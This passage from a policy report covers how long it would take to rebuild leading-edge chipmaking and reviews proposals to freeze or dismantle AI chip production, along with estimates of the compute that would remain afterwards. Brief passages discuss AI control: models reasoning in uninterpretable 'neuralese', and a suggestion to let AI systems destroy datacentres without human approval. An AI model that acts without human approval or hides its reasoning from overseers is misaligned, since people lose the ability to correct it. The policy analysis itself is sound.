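ASML built its first working EUV prototype in 2001. The company told Reuters that getting from there to commercial chips in 2019 took nearly two decades and billions of euros. ASML has elsewhere said it spent more than €6 billion on EUV research. It also drew on decades of earlier work by researchers in Japan, Europe and the American national laboratories. It needed help from its customers in 2012, when Intel, TSMC and Samsung bought almost a quarter of the company for about €3.9 billion and promised another €1.4 billion for research.

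Most of the delay came after EUV lithography was shown to work. In 2008 AMD and IBM announced a working test chip with one layer printed by EUV, but customers couldn't buy chips made with it until 11 years later. The main obstacle was the light source. ASML's sources still produced only about 10 watts around 2012, and they reached 250 watts in 2017.

If Langdao Silex's light source is comparable with ASML's in 2012, and the rest of the technology is equally advanced, China would have commercial EUV chips in about 2033 at ASML's rate of progress. The actual date is probably later, because ASML already had Zeiss's mirrors in 2012. But the estimate suggests that the Chinese project is some years ahead of a newcomer, and that the insiders' date of 2030 is optimistic even for small numbers of chips.

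### Japan's return through Rapidus

Japanese companies' share of world semiconductor sales fell from 50.3% in 1988 to 10.0% in 2019, according to the Taiwanese news report *日本Rapidus獲政府2.3兆日圓力挺 挑戰2奈米晶片盼重振半導體榮光* (吳, 2026). The report attributes the decline particularly to a 1986 trade agreement with the United States that restrained Japan's chip exports, and to the industry's split over the following decades into chip designers and foundries, while Japan's big electronics groups went on doing both.

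Japan lost the skill of running a leading-edge logic fab without any ban on chipmaking. Its companies stopped investing in new logic processes at around 40 nm because they could no longer afford them, and ordered their more advanced chips from TSMC. Japanese companies stayed strong in memory, silicon wafers, chemicals and several kinds of chipmaking equipment, so the country kept many of the suppliers that a leading-edge logic fab needs.

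Eight large companies, among them Toyota, Sony and SoftBank, founded Rapidus in August 2022 to make 2 nm chips in Hokkaido, in northern Japan. Rapidus planned to skip every generation between 40 nm and 2 nm. IBM, which had shown a 2 nm test chip in 2021, agreed to license its process, and Rapidus sent well over a hundred engineers to IBM's research centre in Albany, New York, to learn it. IBM could teach them to make good transistors, but it had given up its own factories in 2015 and had never made 2 nm chips in volume.

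Nearly all of Rapidus's money has come from the state. By June 2026 the Japanese government had given the company ¥2.6 trillion, or about $16 billion, according to TechNews 科技新報's *Rapidus 拚量產晶片，日本政府加碼投資* (2026). Most of that is research funding. Evertiq's *Rapidus Corporation completes $943 million funding round* (2026) puts the company's capital at ¥425 billion after the latest government investment, which implies that private shareholders have contributed only about ¥175 billion.

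Rapidus began building its fab in September 2023 and started up the pilot line 19 months later, in April 2025. It announced its first working 2 nm transistors that summer. By July 2026 it had its EUV equipment running and about 60 potential customers, but none had committed to a large order, according to *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026). One reason is that customers are afraid of TSMC. In 半导体行业观察's *日本斥资1000亿，豪赌2nm* (2026), a Chinese version of a Reuters report, an executive at a potential customer said that if the company moved its orders to Rapidus and the chips failed, it might not get its place at TSMC back.

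In November it became public that Rapidus could not yet make working SRAM, the fast memory built into every processor, according to 东方财富网's *日本芯片初创Rapidus或无法如期量产 关键SRAM技术未能取得突破* (2026). An advanced chip contains hundreds of millions of SRAM cells, and the transistors in each cell have to match closely, so SRAM tests whether a fab can make transistors consistently. Rapidus's chief executive had said in October that preparations for mass production were on schedule, but the company had needed working SRAM by the summer to stay on schedule and was therefore at least several months late.

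On 3 December Rapidus announced a delay. It still expects to make some 2 nm chips by March 2028, but its high-performance chips for AI datacentres will have to wait until the year ending March 2029 or later, according to 凤凰网's *日本Rapidus因AI拉高客户要求推迟尖端芯片量产* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028*, explains that Rapidus gives customers a design kit, a set of rules and data for designing chips that its process can make. The kit for cars and robots is nearly ready, but the one for AI needs more work because customers keep asking for more. Rapidus blames the delay on those demands and not on the SRAM, but both are probably involved, since AI chips use a great deal of SRAM.

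If Rapidus keeps to the new schedule, Japan will have its first 2 nm products between five and six years after the company was founded, and AI chips after at least six. Rapidus would still have to reach a profitable yield.

### Building the fab itself

Fabs can be built fairly quickly. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021) found that 635 fabs built between 1990 and 2020 took an average of 682 days from the start of construction to the start of production. The average was 584 days in Japan and 736 in the United States. Many of the 635 fabs were simpler than a modern leading-edge fab, so a 3 nm plant would probably take longer.

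Recent projects have taken longer. TSMC's first fab in Arizona took more than three and a half years, from the start of construction in April 2021 to volume production at the end of 2024. The company had trouble finding people to install the equipment and brought in experienced workers from Taiwan. Its first fab in Japan, which makes older types of chip, took about 32 months. In January 2022, Intel announced a site in Ohio that was due to start production in 2025. It now expects to start in 2030 or 2031, mostly because it has lacked customers and money.

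TSMC was copying a process that already worked in Taiwan, with its own staff and the same suppliers. Three to four years is therefore a reasonable estimate for the fastest rebuild of a leading-edge fab when only the fab itself is missing. Rapidus had a building and machines in 19 months, and has since spent about another 19 months trying to make its process work.

### How the attempts compare

| Attempt | Starting point | Outside help | Time | Cost |
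|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Germany: megabit memory chip | Up to nine years behind in 1977 | Stolen and secretly bought designs, smuggled machines | 2.6 years from order to working chip; no volume production | Billions of marks; each chip about 100 times the Western cost |
| China: 7 nm chips with DUV | SMIC at 28 nm in 2017 | ASML machines, staff with TSMC experience | About 5 years to the first known chips | Total unknown; prices 40–50% above TSMC's in 2024 |
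| China: EUV machine | No EUV machine in 2019 | Former ASML engineers, second-hand parts | About 6 years to a prototype; working chips hoped for in 2028–2030 | Unknown |
| Japan: 2 nm chips | About 40 nm | IBM process, ASML machines | 5–6 years planned, longer for AI chips | ¥2.6 trillion of public money so far |
| ASML: first EUV machines | Laboratory research | National laboratories, customers' money | 18 years from prototype to commercial chips | More than €6 billion |

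All of the countries in the table could draw on a thriving chip industry elsewhere. East Germany had Western chips to copy, and SMIC makes its 7 nm chips on machines from ASML. The Shenzhen team had help from retired ASML engineers and could buy many parts second-hand. Rapidus can order nearly everything it needs, including EUV machines, which no Japanese company knows how to make. If governments had closed the whole industry and destroyed its equipment, a country that wanted to start again would have to recreate ASML, Zeiss and hundreds of smaller suppliers before it could start building a fab, which takes three or four years. The times in the table may therefore be much too short for that case.

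These timelines may also be too long, because a later team would know that the method works. For most of the 2000s, nobody could be sure that EUV would ever be good enough for production. Nikon and Canon, ASML's main rivals, both gave up on it, and ASML spent years on approaches to the light source that it later abandoned. Jeff Koch, an analyst and former ASML engineer, told Reuters that a Chinese EUV machine was "just a question of timeline" because commercial EUV now exists. A team with the patents, the old manuals and some of the former staff could avoid many of the dead ends.

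Countries trying to catch up also had to match competitors who kept improving. East Germany finished its megabit chip when Toshiba was already working on the next generation, and Rapidus is late partly because its customers' demands keep rising. After a worldwide closure, competitors would no longer be advancing, and a country would not need a 2 nm process to have the best chips in the world. SMIC's 7 nm process, which it runs without EUV, might be enough.

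## Proposals to halt, cap or dismantle advanced chip production

Few people who want to restrict chipmaking call for closing fabs worldwide. The most detailed proposal, a draft treaty from 2025, would keep fabs open under inspection. Other proposals would stop fabs from making AI chips or deny them new machines. The proposals to destroy fabs are short, and their supporters have not worked out most of the details.

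### From relinquishment to chip fabs

In April 2000, Bill Joy, who co-founded Sun Microsystems and helped design its processors, warned in an essay for *Wired* that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics might soon allow a small group, or a machine that copied itself, to cause destruction on a scale that only states had managed before. He saw no reliable defence, so he called for "relinquishment", meaning that people should stop pursuing the most dangerous kinds of knowledge. The American decision to give up biological weapons encouraged him, and he hoped governments could verify a similar commitment in commercial laboratories. Much of his fear of robots rested on a forecast that computers would be a million times as powerful by 2030, but he proposed limits on knowledge, not on chip production.

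*Slowing Moore's Law*, a 2012 essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, shifted the focus to chip factories (fabs). Branwen was thinking mainly about brain emulation, which means running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer. That would take enormous amounts of cheap computing power, which depended on ever more advanced fabs. Branwen argued that because fabs were few and expensive, governments could delay brain emulation by regulating them, without having to control what researchers knew.

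By about 2023, with language models improving quickly, other writers had narrowed the target to the parallel processors that AI uses. One compared these processors to enriched uranium. The basic physics of an atomic bomb and the basic design of a language model are both fairly easy to learn, but building either one requires an ingredient that only a large industry can supply. The comparison fits the suppliers well but the customers poorly, because enrichment plants serve reactors and weapons makers, whereas a 3 nm line also makes phone processors.

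### MIRI's draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a treaty article by article, with notes explaining the reasoning. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit. MIRI expects superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at every kind of thinking, to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. The website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a book by two of MIRI's leaders, has another version of the treaty. The articles on chips and research have the same numbers in both versions, but the definitions within Article II are numbered differently.

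The United States and China would lead the coalition. Members would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ FLOP (single arithmetic operations) and monitor runs above 10²². The ban would have prohibited the training of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Members would also have 120 days to move every cluster of AI chips with more computing speed than 16 Nvidia H100s into declared buildings, where inspectors could check how the owner used it. This threshold is twice the limit that the book calls clearly safe, according to a note to If Anyone Builds It's *Article II*.

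An unmonitored cluster just under the size limit would take years to break the training limit. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, so 16 of them running at 50% of full speed perform about 7.9 × 10¹⁵ a second. At that rate, they need about 126 million seconds, or four years, to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues get two years because they assume 8-bit numbers, which the chip handles twice as fast.

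But algorithmic progress would soon undo this. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, an AI that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would need 1/81 as much computing power in four years, and the same 16 chips could train it in about 18 days. The treaty therefore restricts research as well as chips.

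The treaty would restrict two kinds of chip research: advances in fabricating "AI-relevant" chips, and the design of faster or more efficient AI chips. An international agency would decide which projects to monitor and which to forbid, and nobody could fund, teach or publish the forbidden ones. *Article VIII* in If Anyone Builds It is worded more broadly than the paper, which restricts only work that would bring superintelligence materially closer or make the treaty harder to verify. Neither version defines "AI-relevant". AI chips and phone processors share the same process nodes, so a strict agency could stop TSMC, Samsung and Intel from developing almost any new node. The proposal is a research freeze, the mildest level of rollback, with a serious means of enforcement.

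Production would continue. Inspectors would follow each AI chip from the making of its memory and logic die to its installation in a declared datacentre. A plant that they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips until they could. The American and Chinese governments, which would run the treaty's executive council, could also cap the world's yearly output, leaving enough to replace ageing chips and expand modestly. Trade would follow these rules:

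| | Sales between members | Sales to non-members |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Normally approved, and tracked | Normally refused |
| Equipment for making AI chips | Only if the whole executive council agrees | Normally refused |
| Other chips at 28 nm or newer, and equipment for them | Unrestricted | Only with authorisation |

The rules for equipment are stricter than those for chips because an AI chip is useful for only a few years, while a fab can turn out new ones for much longer. Scher and colleagues were especially worried that a country might join, build up a chip industry and then leave. If the council consisted only of the United States and China, their solution would let each country veto the sale of EUV machines to the other's chipmakers, including Intel. Each would have a reason to block the other's expansion, so the number of advanced fabs might hardly grow even without a formal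 cap.

Taiwan could not easily sign such a treaty, just as it could not join the Montreal Protocol. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement that covers Taiwan's nuclear power. Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets international inspectors into its nuclear plants under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

The draft treaty uses the 28 nm figure only to define "advanced computer chips", and the one duty in its production rules that depends on this definition is in the bottom row of the table. Members could make as many non-AI chips as they liked, at any node, and sell them to each other freely. One online commenter wrongly cited the treaty as restricting all technology at 28 nm and below, which would cover most of the chips in a modern phone. Because the draft defines AI chips as a kind of advanced chip, an AI processor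 made at 40 nm would seem to fall outside the production rules, although a big enough cluster of them should still fall under the 16-chip limit.

Scher and colleagues considered going further by having governments decommission existing chips and the supply chain behind them. They estimated that a country that broke the treaty might then need a decade or more to build the infrastructure for superintelligence. They preferred to keep the chips because they thought that inspectors could track them and verify their use, and that the longer warning was not clearly worth the loss of every AI service.

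That judgement dates from 2025 and rests on the assumption that inspectors would mainly have to recognise training. The AI systems of August 2025 did not seem able to speed up AI research much, so inspectors could let people run them. Scher and colleagues warned that a treaty would become harder to verify as models improved, and models have improved a great deal since. If running a model can advance AI research, inspectors have to know what the model is working on, which is far more intrusive than checking whether a chip is being used to train a new one.

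### Stopping only the AI chips

MIRI proposes a ban on all new AI chips as a fallback if monitoring fails. Inspectors would still have to visit the fabs to check that they had closed or switched to other products. Itay Knaan Harpaz, a software executive, argued in early 2026 that governments should start with a complete halt to the production and sale of new AI processors for datacentre training clusters. Governments would enforce the halt through export controls on EUV machines and agreements with chipmakers.

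His main reason is the spread of openly released models, which trail the best private models by three to about 15 months, depending on the measure. However careful the leading companies are, anyone can soon download a model about as capable as theirs and strip out its safeguards. Limits on hardware would apply to all developers, careful or not.

Knaan Harpaz is also much less confident than MIRI about inspection. He considers datacentres easy to hide and fabs hard to hide, and he told a critic that he did not believe anyone could verify limits on software or on the use of computing power. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a datacentre with 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about 1,000, and they expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. These estimates support MIRI's view of the sites where companies train their largest models,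 and give some support to Knaan Harpaz's doubts about smaller ones. A government could therefore let chip production continue if it wanted only to prevent giant training runs, but it would have reason to stop production if it feared what could be done with a thousand chips.

His halt on making chips "for training" would have to cover nearly all datacentre AI chips, because the same processor can train a model or run one and manufacturers cannot know which a customer intends. He accepts that this would disrupt scientific computing, weather modelling and medical imaging, and puts the economic cost in the trillions of dollars. He replies that existing chips would keep doing today's work. They would at first, but a long halt would outlast them and eventually end those uses too.

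If researchers kept improving algorithms during a freeze on hardware, AI could advance suddenly when the freeze ended. Knaan Harpaz responds that governments could lift the freeze gradually. They could do that if they ended it by agreement, but a country that broke away would set its own pace.

Knaan Harpaz also thinks governments should act soon because stopping gets more expensive every year. By early 2026, seven technology companies with large stakes in AI made up 34% of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. AI investment accounted for 20% to 40% of American economic growth in 2025. One reader doubted that the political incentives to continue were growing, because public concern about wages was rising. Both could be right, since a ban can become more expensive and more popular at the same time. Harpaz admits that he is far surer of the need to stop than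 of the conditions for starting again.

### Denying fabs new machines

An article summarised in AInauten's *From Bill Gates to Bernie Sanders, most agree the AI arms race* proposes that the European Union ban exports of ASML's machines to force a pause in AI development. Because ASML is the only maker of EUV lithography machines, Europe could act without waiting for the United States and China to agree.

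An export ban would limit the growth of chipmaking much more than its present output, because chipmakers would keep the machines they have. It would have a stronger effect if it also covered spare parts and the engineers who service the machines. AInauten's newsletter objects that European industry would suffer first and that the United States and China would speed up their own chip programmes. The second objection is serious in the long term, because a ban by Europe alone would give the United States the same reason China already has to develop its own EUV machine.

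The Dutch commentator Boekestijn (2026) wants to use the same leverage for the opposite purpose. In *Europa moet trachten wederkerigheid af te dwingen bij de VS*, he argues that Europe should refuse ASML machines to the United States unless Europeans get access to the most advanced American AI models. If that fails, he wants Europe to talk to China. He also wants Europe to build its own AI chips in large numbers, so his plan would probably lead to more fabs worldwide.

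The EU is already arguing with Washington about much narrower limits on sales to China, so it is a long way from giving up sales to every market. Reiners (2026), in *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*, warned in November that ASML could face renewed American pressure to cut its sales to China. Later that month the EU told Washington not to impose its restrictions on Europe, according to Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026).

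### Dismantling the supply chain

David Krueger is an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal and runs Evitable, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI. In January 2026 he wrote an essay, *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026), and a USA Today opinion piece, "No, AI isn't inevitable. We should stop it while we can." *A Radical Proposal* (2026), a news report, dates the opinion piece to 24 January and describes it as a call for an internationally coordinated halt to advanced AI chip production. AllMind's investor summary, *No, AI isn't inevitable. We should stop it while we can*, adds that Krueger singled out TSMC and ASML, wanted governments to ban or restrict datacentre construction, and called for international negotiations that year.

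In the spring Krueger went further and set out a plan to "systematically dismantle the compute supply chain". Under an international agreement, governments would get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them, and could check on each other's compliance. He thinks American and Chinese participation might be enough to bring in most other countries, and he sees the United States as the main obstacle because it is furthest ahead.

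Under the plan, governments would buy out the companies and buy back stray chips from anyone who handed them in, perhaps well above the market price. They would then have to stop people from restarting the industry, which might mean monitoring its former workers. Krueger thinks this would fall far short of mass surveillance. It would still be a large task, since most of the industry's engineers would be looking for work.

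Krueger argues that removing the hardware in advance would make governments less likely to take drastic measures out of fear. If dangerous AI gradually became cheaper to build, they might drift into monitoring everyone's computers. If a disaster came suddenly, they might bomb each other's datacentres and risk a world war. Krueger acknowledges that his argument depends on acting early, because each year there are more chips to find and the technology for making them spreads further. Scher and colleagues share that worry, but hope that inspection can deal with it.

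Krueger is less convincing when he suggests that consumers would lose little except AI if a decade of progress in AI hardware were reversed, because phones and laptops have barely improved lately. A decade ago the newest chips in volume production were at 14 and 16 nm. Closing everything at 7 nm and below would remove about four-fifths of TSMC's wafer revenue, a good part of which comes from phones and ordinary computers. People could manage with the phones of 2016, but phone makers would have to redesign nearly every current model, and the older nodes do not have enough spare capacity to supply them all. Governments could avoid much of this disruption by banning AI chips and keeping the fabs, but the breakout time would then be much shorter.

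### Plan A and the shutdown alternative

By contrast, in *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 while the world's computing power keeps growing. The forecasting group calls this Plan A and recommends it. The blogger Scott Alexander describes it as "a wish list, a positive vision" in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group believes that people cannot prevent superintelligence altogether but can slow it down enough for the world to prepare.

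Under the treaty in Plan A, regulators would hold back new algorithms so that most AI progress came from larger training runs. Researchers would have to publish their methods, which would reduce the reward for racing to discover them. Governments would know where the big clusters were and could regulate their use.

Even this plan might one day limit ordinary chips. If consumer hardware production looked likely to roughly double, governments might have to cap it and let manufacturers trade permits, or have the chips redesigned so that they couldn't be used to train AI. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* estimates that this would not happen until the mid-2030s at current growth rates, and stresses that nobody would confiscate existing laptops or phones.

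The scenario also includes a shutdown, Plan S, described in much less detail. The group thinks the plan's main weakness is that the agreement would probably break down eventually and the race would then resume. Replying to a critic, a team member wrote that they had included Plan S because it was a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A".

Readers soon suggested making a shutdown harder to reverse. One asked why the governments in the story, which cooperate so closely, could not also destroy the fabs, the best EUV machines and the equipment for making those machines, and disperse the teams that understood them. This is the deepest kind of rollback, and it addresses the main objection to Plan S because nobody could resume the race quickly if the agreement collapsed. Someone who appears to be one of the scenario's writers replied that the idea might be as good as Plan A or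 better, but warned that a secret project's hidden chips would matter much more if everyone else had given theirs up.

Another reader wanted to shut down the older DUV machines too, and estimated that this would return chipmaking to roughly its 2005 level (the first iPhone went on sale in 2007). That would also deal with the risk that SMIC's DUV lines became the best in the world. But it would affect every kind of computer, and the reader conceded that it would be much harder politically than shutting down AI alone.

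An employee of Lightcone, which helped produce the scenario, preferred either a long shutdown or a variant called Plan A*, in which governments would tightly restrict the supply of computing power but let algorithms improve. The employee guessed that this alone might gain 15 to 30 years in many cases, but gave no calculation.

### Should hardware or software grow first?

Forethought, a British research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, has made the most careful case for restricting hardware first. Its *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* concerns an "intelligence explosion", a feedback loop in which AI systems do AI research and so produce better AI systems, ever faster. Plan A would pause just before the loop started. But while governments held the loop back, companies would be building computers that could make it run faster.

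Forethought works out the effect from the AI Futures Project's own numbers. Computing power grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and about another hundredfold by 2040. The project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If it would have taken a year in 2030, a later breakdown of the treaty would have these results:

| Year of breakdown | Computing power compared with 2030 | Length of the intelligence explosion |
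|---|---|---|
| 2030 | Same | 1 year |
| 2033 | About 100 times | About two weeks |
| 2040 | About 10,000 times | About 14 hours |

The last figure is too long an extrapolation to take literally. It assumes that the fivefold rule holds over four successive tenfold increases and that no other step, such as a physical experiment, slows the loop. The direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. Plan A would give governments more time before an intelligence explosion but less time during one.

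Algorithms that regulators had banned would add to the problem, because companies would publish them and a government that broke the agreement could then adopt years of improvements almost at once. More countries and companies would also own enough hardware to try.

The AI Futures Project recognises this danger and proposes to counter it with a threat it calls Mutually Assured Compute Destruction. The United States would put nearly all its datacentres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. The chips would also stop working unless the rival government kept sending permission. If either country cheated, the other would destroy the cheater's datacentres.

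Forethought doubts that anyone could detect cheating and respond within days, and it is even less sure that governments would choose to respond. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American datacentres, but it would then lose its own, and the Americans might already have copied their improved AI elsewhere. To prevent the United States from quickly rebuilding, China would also have to destroy American chip fabs and automated factories, which by then might make up most of the physical economy. Plan A thus avoids closing fabs in normal times but relies on a threat to destroy them in a crisis, when the economy would depend on them most. Forethought suggests that governments could hand the decision to AI systems that would act without human approval, but I expect few governments would accept this.

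The alternative is to ban building new computing capacity and fabs, but let AI improve slowly through better software. If the ban broke down, there would be much less hardware to exploit.

Forethought gives two substantial arguments against its own suggestion. The first is that computing power can make AI safer. Developers with plenty of it can use very large models that reason in ordinary language, which people can read, but developers with less would be under pressure to use smaller models that reason in "neuralese", streams of numbers that nobody can easily interpret. Forethought calls this "a big deal", though it adds that researchers will have to learn to control such models eventually. The second is that software leaks, so a secret project would benefit from every improvement made by the legal ones. Better security would help, as would algorithms that work only on very large or specialised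 machines.

Forethought is unsure which approach is safer but leans towards restricting hardware first, because that choice is easier to undo. A government could end a hardware freeze and start building again, but to reverse hardware growth it would have to persuade owners to destroy very expensive datacentres and fabs.

The argument is persuasive, but it only supports a freeze. If the existing fabs kept running on other products and ASML stayed in business, expansion could resume within three or four years, the time it takes to build a new fab. Destroying the fabs and dispersing their teams would remove the flexibility that Forethought values. Supporters of dismantling want the decision to be hard to reverse because they expect later governments to be tempted to undo it.

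The strength of Forethought's objection also depends on the size of the risk. Someone who thinks an intelligence explosion would almost certainly kill everyone at any speed would consider a faster one hardly worse and welcome any delay. The objection is strongest for people who think the present path is fairly safe, perhaps because they expect a shortage of computing power, which Plan A would remove, to prevent an explosion altogether.

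The choice also affects the balance between the two leading powers. Forethought puts the American share of the world's computing power before the deal at 80% and the Chinese share at 8%. Under Plan A, the American share falls to 35% by 2040 and the Chinese share rises to 20%. Forethought sees this as a danger, since China would be in a far stronger position if the agreement failed. The Chinese government would see it as the main reason to sign. A freeze would instead preserve a tenfold American lead, which makes it harder to believe Knaan Harpaz's view that China would welcome a freeze as a way of keeping the gap manageable.

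### The case against any ban

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed treaty would sacrifice useful AI, damage industry and financial markets, and end America's lead. They also accept that authoritarian governments could abuse a system for tracking chips and researchers. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would outweigh these drawbacks, and that uncontrolled AI development could concentrate power in even fewer hands. Readers who think the risk is far lower than 10%, or who doubt that a ban would reduce it much, have no reason to accept the drawbacks.

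Some opponents deny that the danger is close. In February 2026, Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* argued that strict controls on chip exports to China made sense only if superintelligence was near and depended on the best chips. It claimed that progress from larger models seemed to have stalled. The article was about exports, but its reasoning counts even more strongly against a production ban, which would cost far more. AI's rapid progress during the rest of 2026 has badly weakened the claim that progress had stalled, but not the argument that a ban is justified only if the threat is real and depends on chips.

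A partial ban might also move production instead of ending it. According to AllMind, enforcement problems and lobbying by the big datacentre companies would probably prevent a total moratorium, while demand might shift to other countries and governments might subsidise new chipmakers at home. There could then be more fabs in more places, which would make any later agreement harder to negotiate and verify.

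The most serious objection for supporters is that chips may matter less than they assume. One critic of *AI 2040* expects researchers to find an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and would therefore prioritize restricting research and its publication. If the critic is right, superhuman AI could run on computers people already own, even if governments closed every leading-edge fab. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would fail if a method that needed far less computing power succeeded. Another participant in the discussion replied that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on large-scale computing, because many improvements work, or show up in tests, only on big models. If that estimate is roughly right, a freeze on chips would also slow progress in algorithms.

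## How much computing power AI would lose if the fabs closed

Closing the fabs would leave the chips already in datacentres running, so how much AI would lose depends on how many of those chips there are, how quickly they fail, and how far better software can compensate. On most estimates, software improvements would more than offset the failed chips for at least several years. AI would still progress much more slowly than it does now, because it would no longer gain a huge amount of new hardware every year.

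### The chips that already exist

By the end of 2025, companies had sold AI chips with the combined speed of about 20 million Nvidia H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Installing chips takes a few months, so only 12–16 million H100-equivalents were running. The stock had tripled in a year.

The stock of AI computing power is much larger now. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Buyers bought about 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025. At that growth rate, they would buy about 33 million in 2026, bringing the total stock above 50 million by the end of the year. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million in the third quarter alone, according to You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to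 2M H100-equivalents*. If the fabs closed at the end of 2026, chips already in production would add perhaps another 15 million over the next four months, and the stock would peak at around 65 million.

Most of what AI would lose is hardware that does not exist yet. Without a closure, the stock would reach nearly 800 million H100-equivalents in three years if sales kept growing at the present rate, or 400 million if the stock only doubled each year. Three years after a closure, it would be a little under 50 million, assuming a tenth of the chips failed each year. AI would therefore have roughly an eighth to a sixteenth of the hardware it would otherwise have had. The lower growth rate may be more realistic. Spending on AI chips and datacentres is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI doubts that it can rise fast enough to sustain the present growth unless AI dramatically speeds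 up the economy.

Closing the fabs would constrain the leading AI companies later than everyone else. At the end of 2025, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 10–15% of the chips then running. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the total. The rest ran recommendation systems and smaller companies' models, among other things. A company with enough money could keep adding computing power for years by outbidding those users.

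Individual training runs could grow even more. At 40% of full speed, the chips OpenAI had in late 2025 could perform about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* puts present training runs at about 10²⁶ FLOP, so those chips could in principle support a run about 60 times larger. The practical limit is lower because OpenAI also needs its chips for customers and experiments, and linking chips at many sites is difficult. Even so, the largest training runs could keep growing for several years after the last fab closed.

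### How long the chips would last

There is little public evidence on how quickly AI chips fail. In 2024 Meta reported that faults in processors or their memory had interrupted a training run on 16,384 H100s about 220 times in 54 days. If every interruption had destroyed a chip, Meta would have been losing about 9% of these chips a year. Some faulty chips need only a restart or a repair, so the permanent losses were probably lower.

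Normally, owners retire many chips that still work, because newer ones do more for the same electricity. Cloud companies usually write off their servers over five or six years. After a closure, owners could not buy newer chips, so they would keep old ones running and strip broken servers for parts. About two-thirds of the stock at the end of 2026 would also be less than a year old.

Losses would rise as chips aged and failed more often, and would rise further if the closure covered every advanced chip, because that would also cut off the supply of networking chips that datacentres need. A loss of 10% a year seems a reasonable middle estimate. At that rate half the chips would be gone after six and a half years, compared with over 13 years at 5% and about three at 20%.

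### What better software adds

A simple model combines algorithmic progress with the loss of chips:

usable computing power after t years = stock × (1 − r)ᵗ × gᵗ

Here r is the share of chips lost each year and g is yearly algorithmic progress. If g is 3, training a model as capable as one of today's will take a third as much computing power with next year's methods.

If 10% of chips are lost each year (r = 10%) and software becomes three times as efficient (g = 3), usable computing power grows by a factor of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 a year. After two years it would be about 7 times as large, even though 19% of the chips had gone. At that rate of chip loss, usable computing power falls only if g is below 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.11. If g stayed at 3, the world would have to lose two-thirds of its chips every year to hold usable computing power steady.

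MIRI's draft treaty uses a value of 3 for g, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three other common estimates close to that. Epoch AI found that the computing power needed for a given performance halves every eight months, which makes g about 2.8. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, guessed about 4 in 2025, and a study based on the falling prices of AI models gave about 3.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a much higher estimate, 16 to 60 times a year, based on how quickly the minimum computing power used to train a model of a given ability falls. A critic objected that the result depends heavily on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose developers had used computing power inefficiently, so later models could easily improve on their efficiency. The figure may still be relevant to a secret project trying to match a model that somebody else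 has already built, but it is a poor guide to how fast the best models improve.

The model covers training, but running AI also gets cheaper. Jason Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times while raw computing power grew 2.6 times. Astral Codex Ten says that the price of running AI falls about 40-fold a year. Some of these gains come from better chips and would stop if the fabs closed, but better software would keep making each surviving chip more useful. Trained models are files, so they would not get worse as chips failed, but there would be fewer chips to run them on.

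### Whether software progress depends on hardware

This model's weakness is that it treats g as independent of hardware. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that better algorithms had cut the computing power needed for a given performance about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They considered whether some algorithms help more in larger training runs, but left this out of their main model because their data suggested the effect was negligible.

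In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models and removed one improvement at a time to measure how much more computing power the models then needed. Most of the improvements saved less than half of the computing power. Together they increased training efficiency less than tenfold, which was less than the product of their separate gains.

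They then compared the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models, with the LSTM, the design it replaced. To reach an easy target, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing power as the Transformer. To reach a harder one, it needed 29 times as much. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, and Gundlach and colleagues calculated what it would have been in the larger training runs of 2023:

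| Source of improvement | Gain in efficiency at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| Switch from the LSTM to the Transformer | 352 times |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7 times |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 times |
| Total | About 3,360 times |

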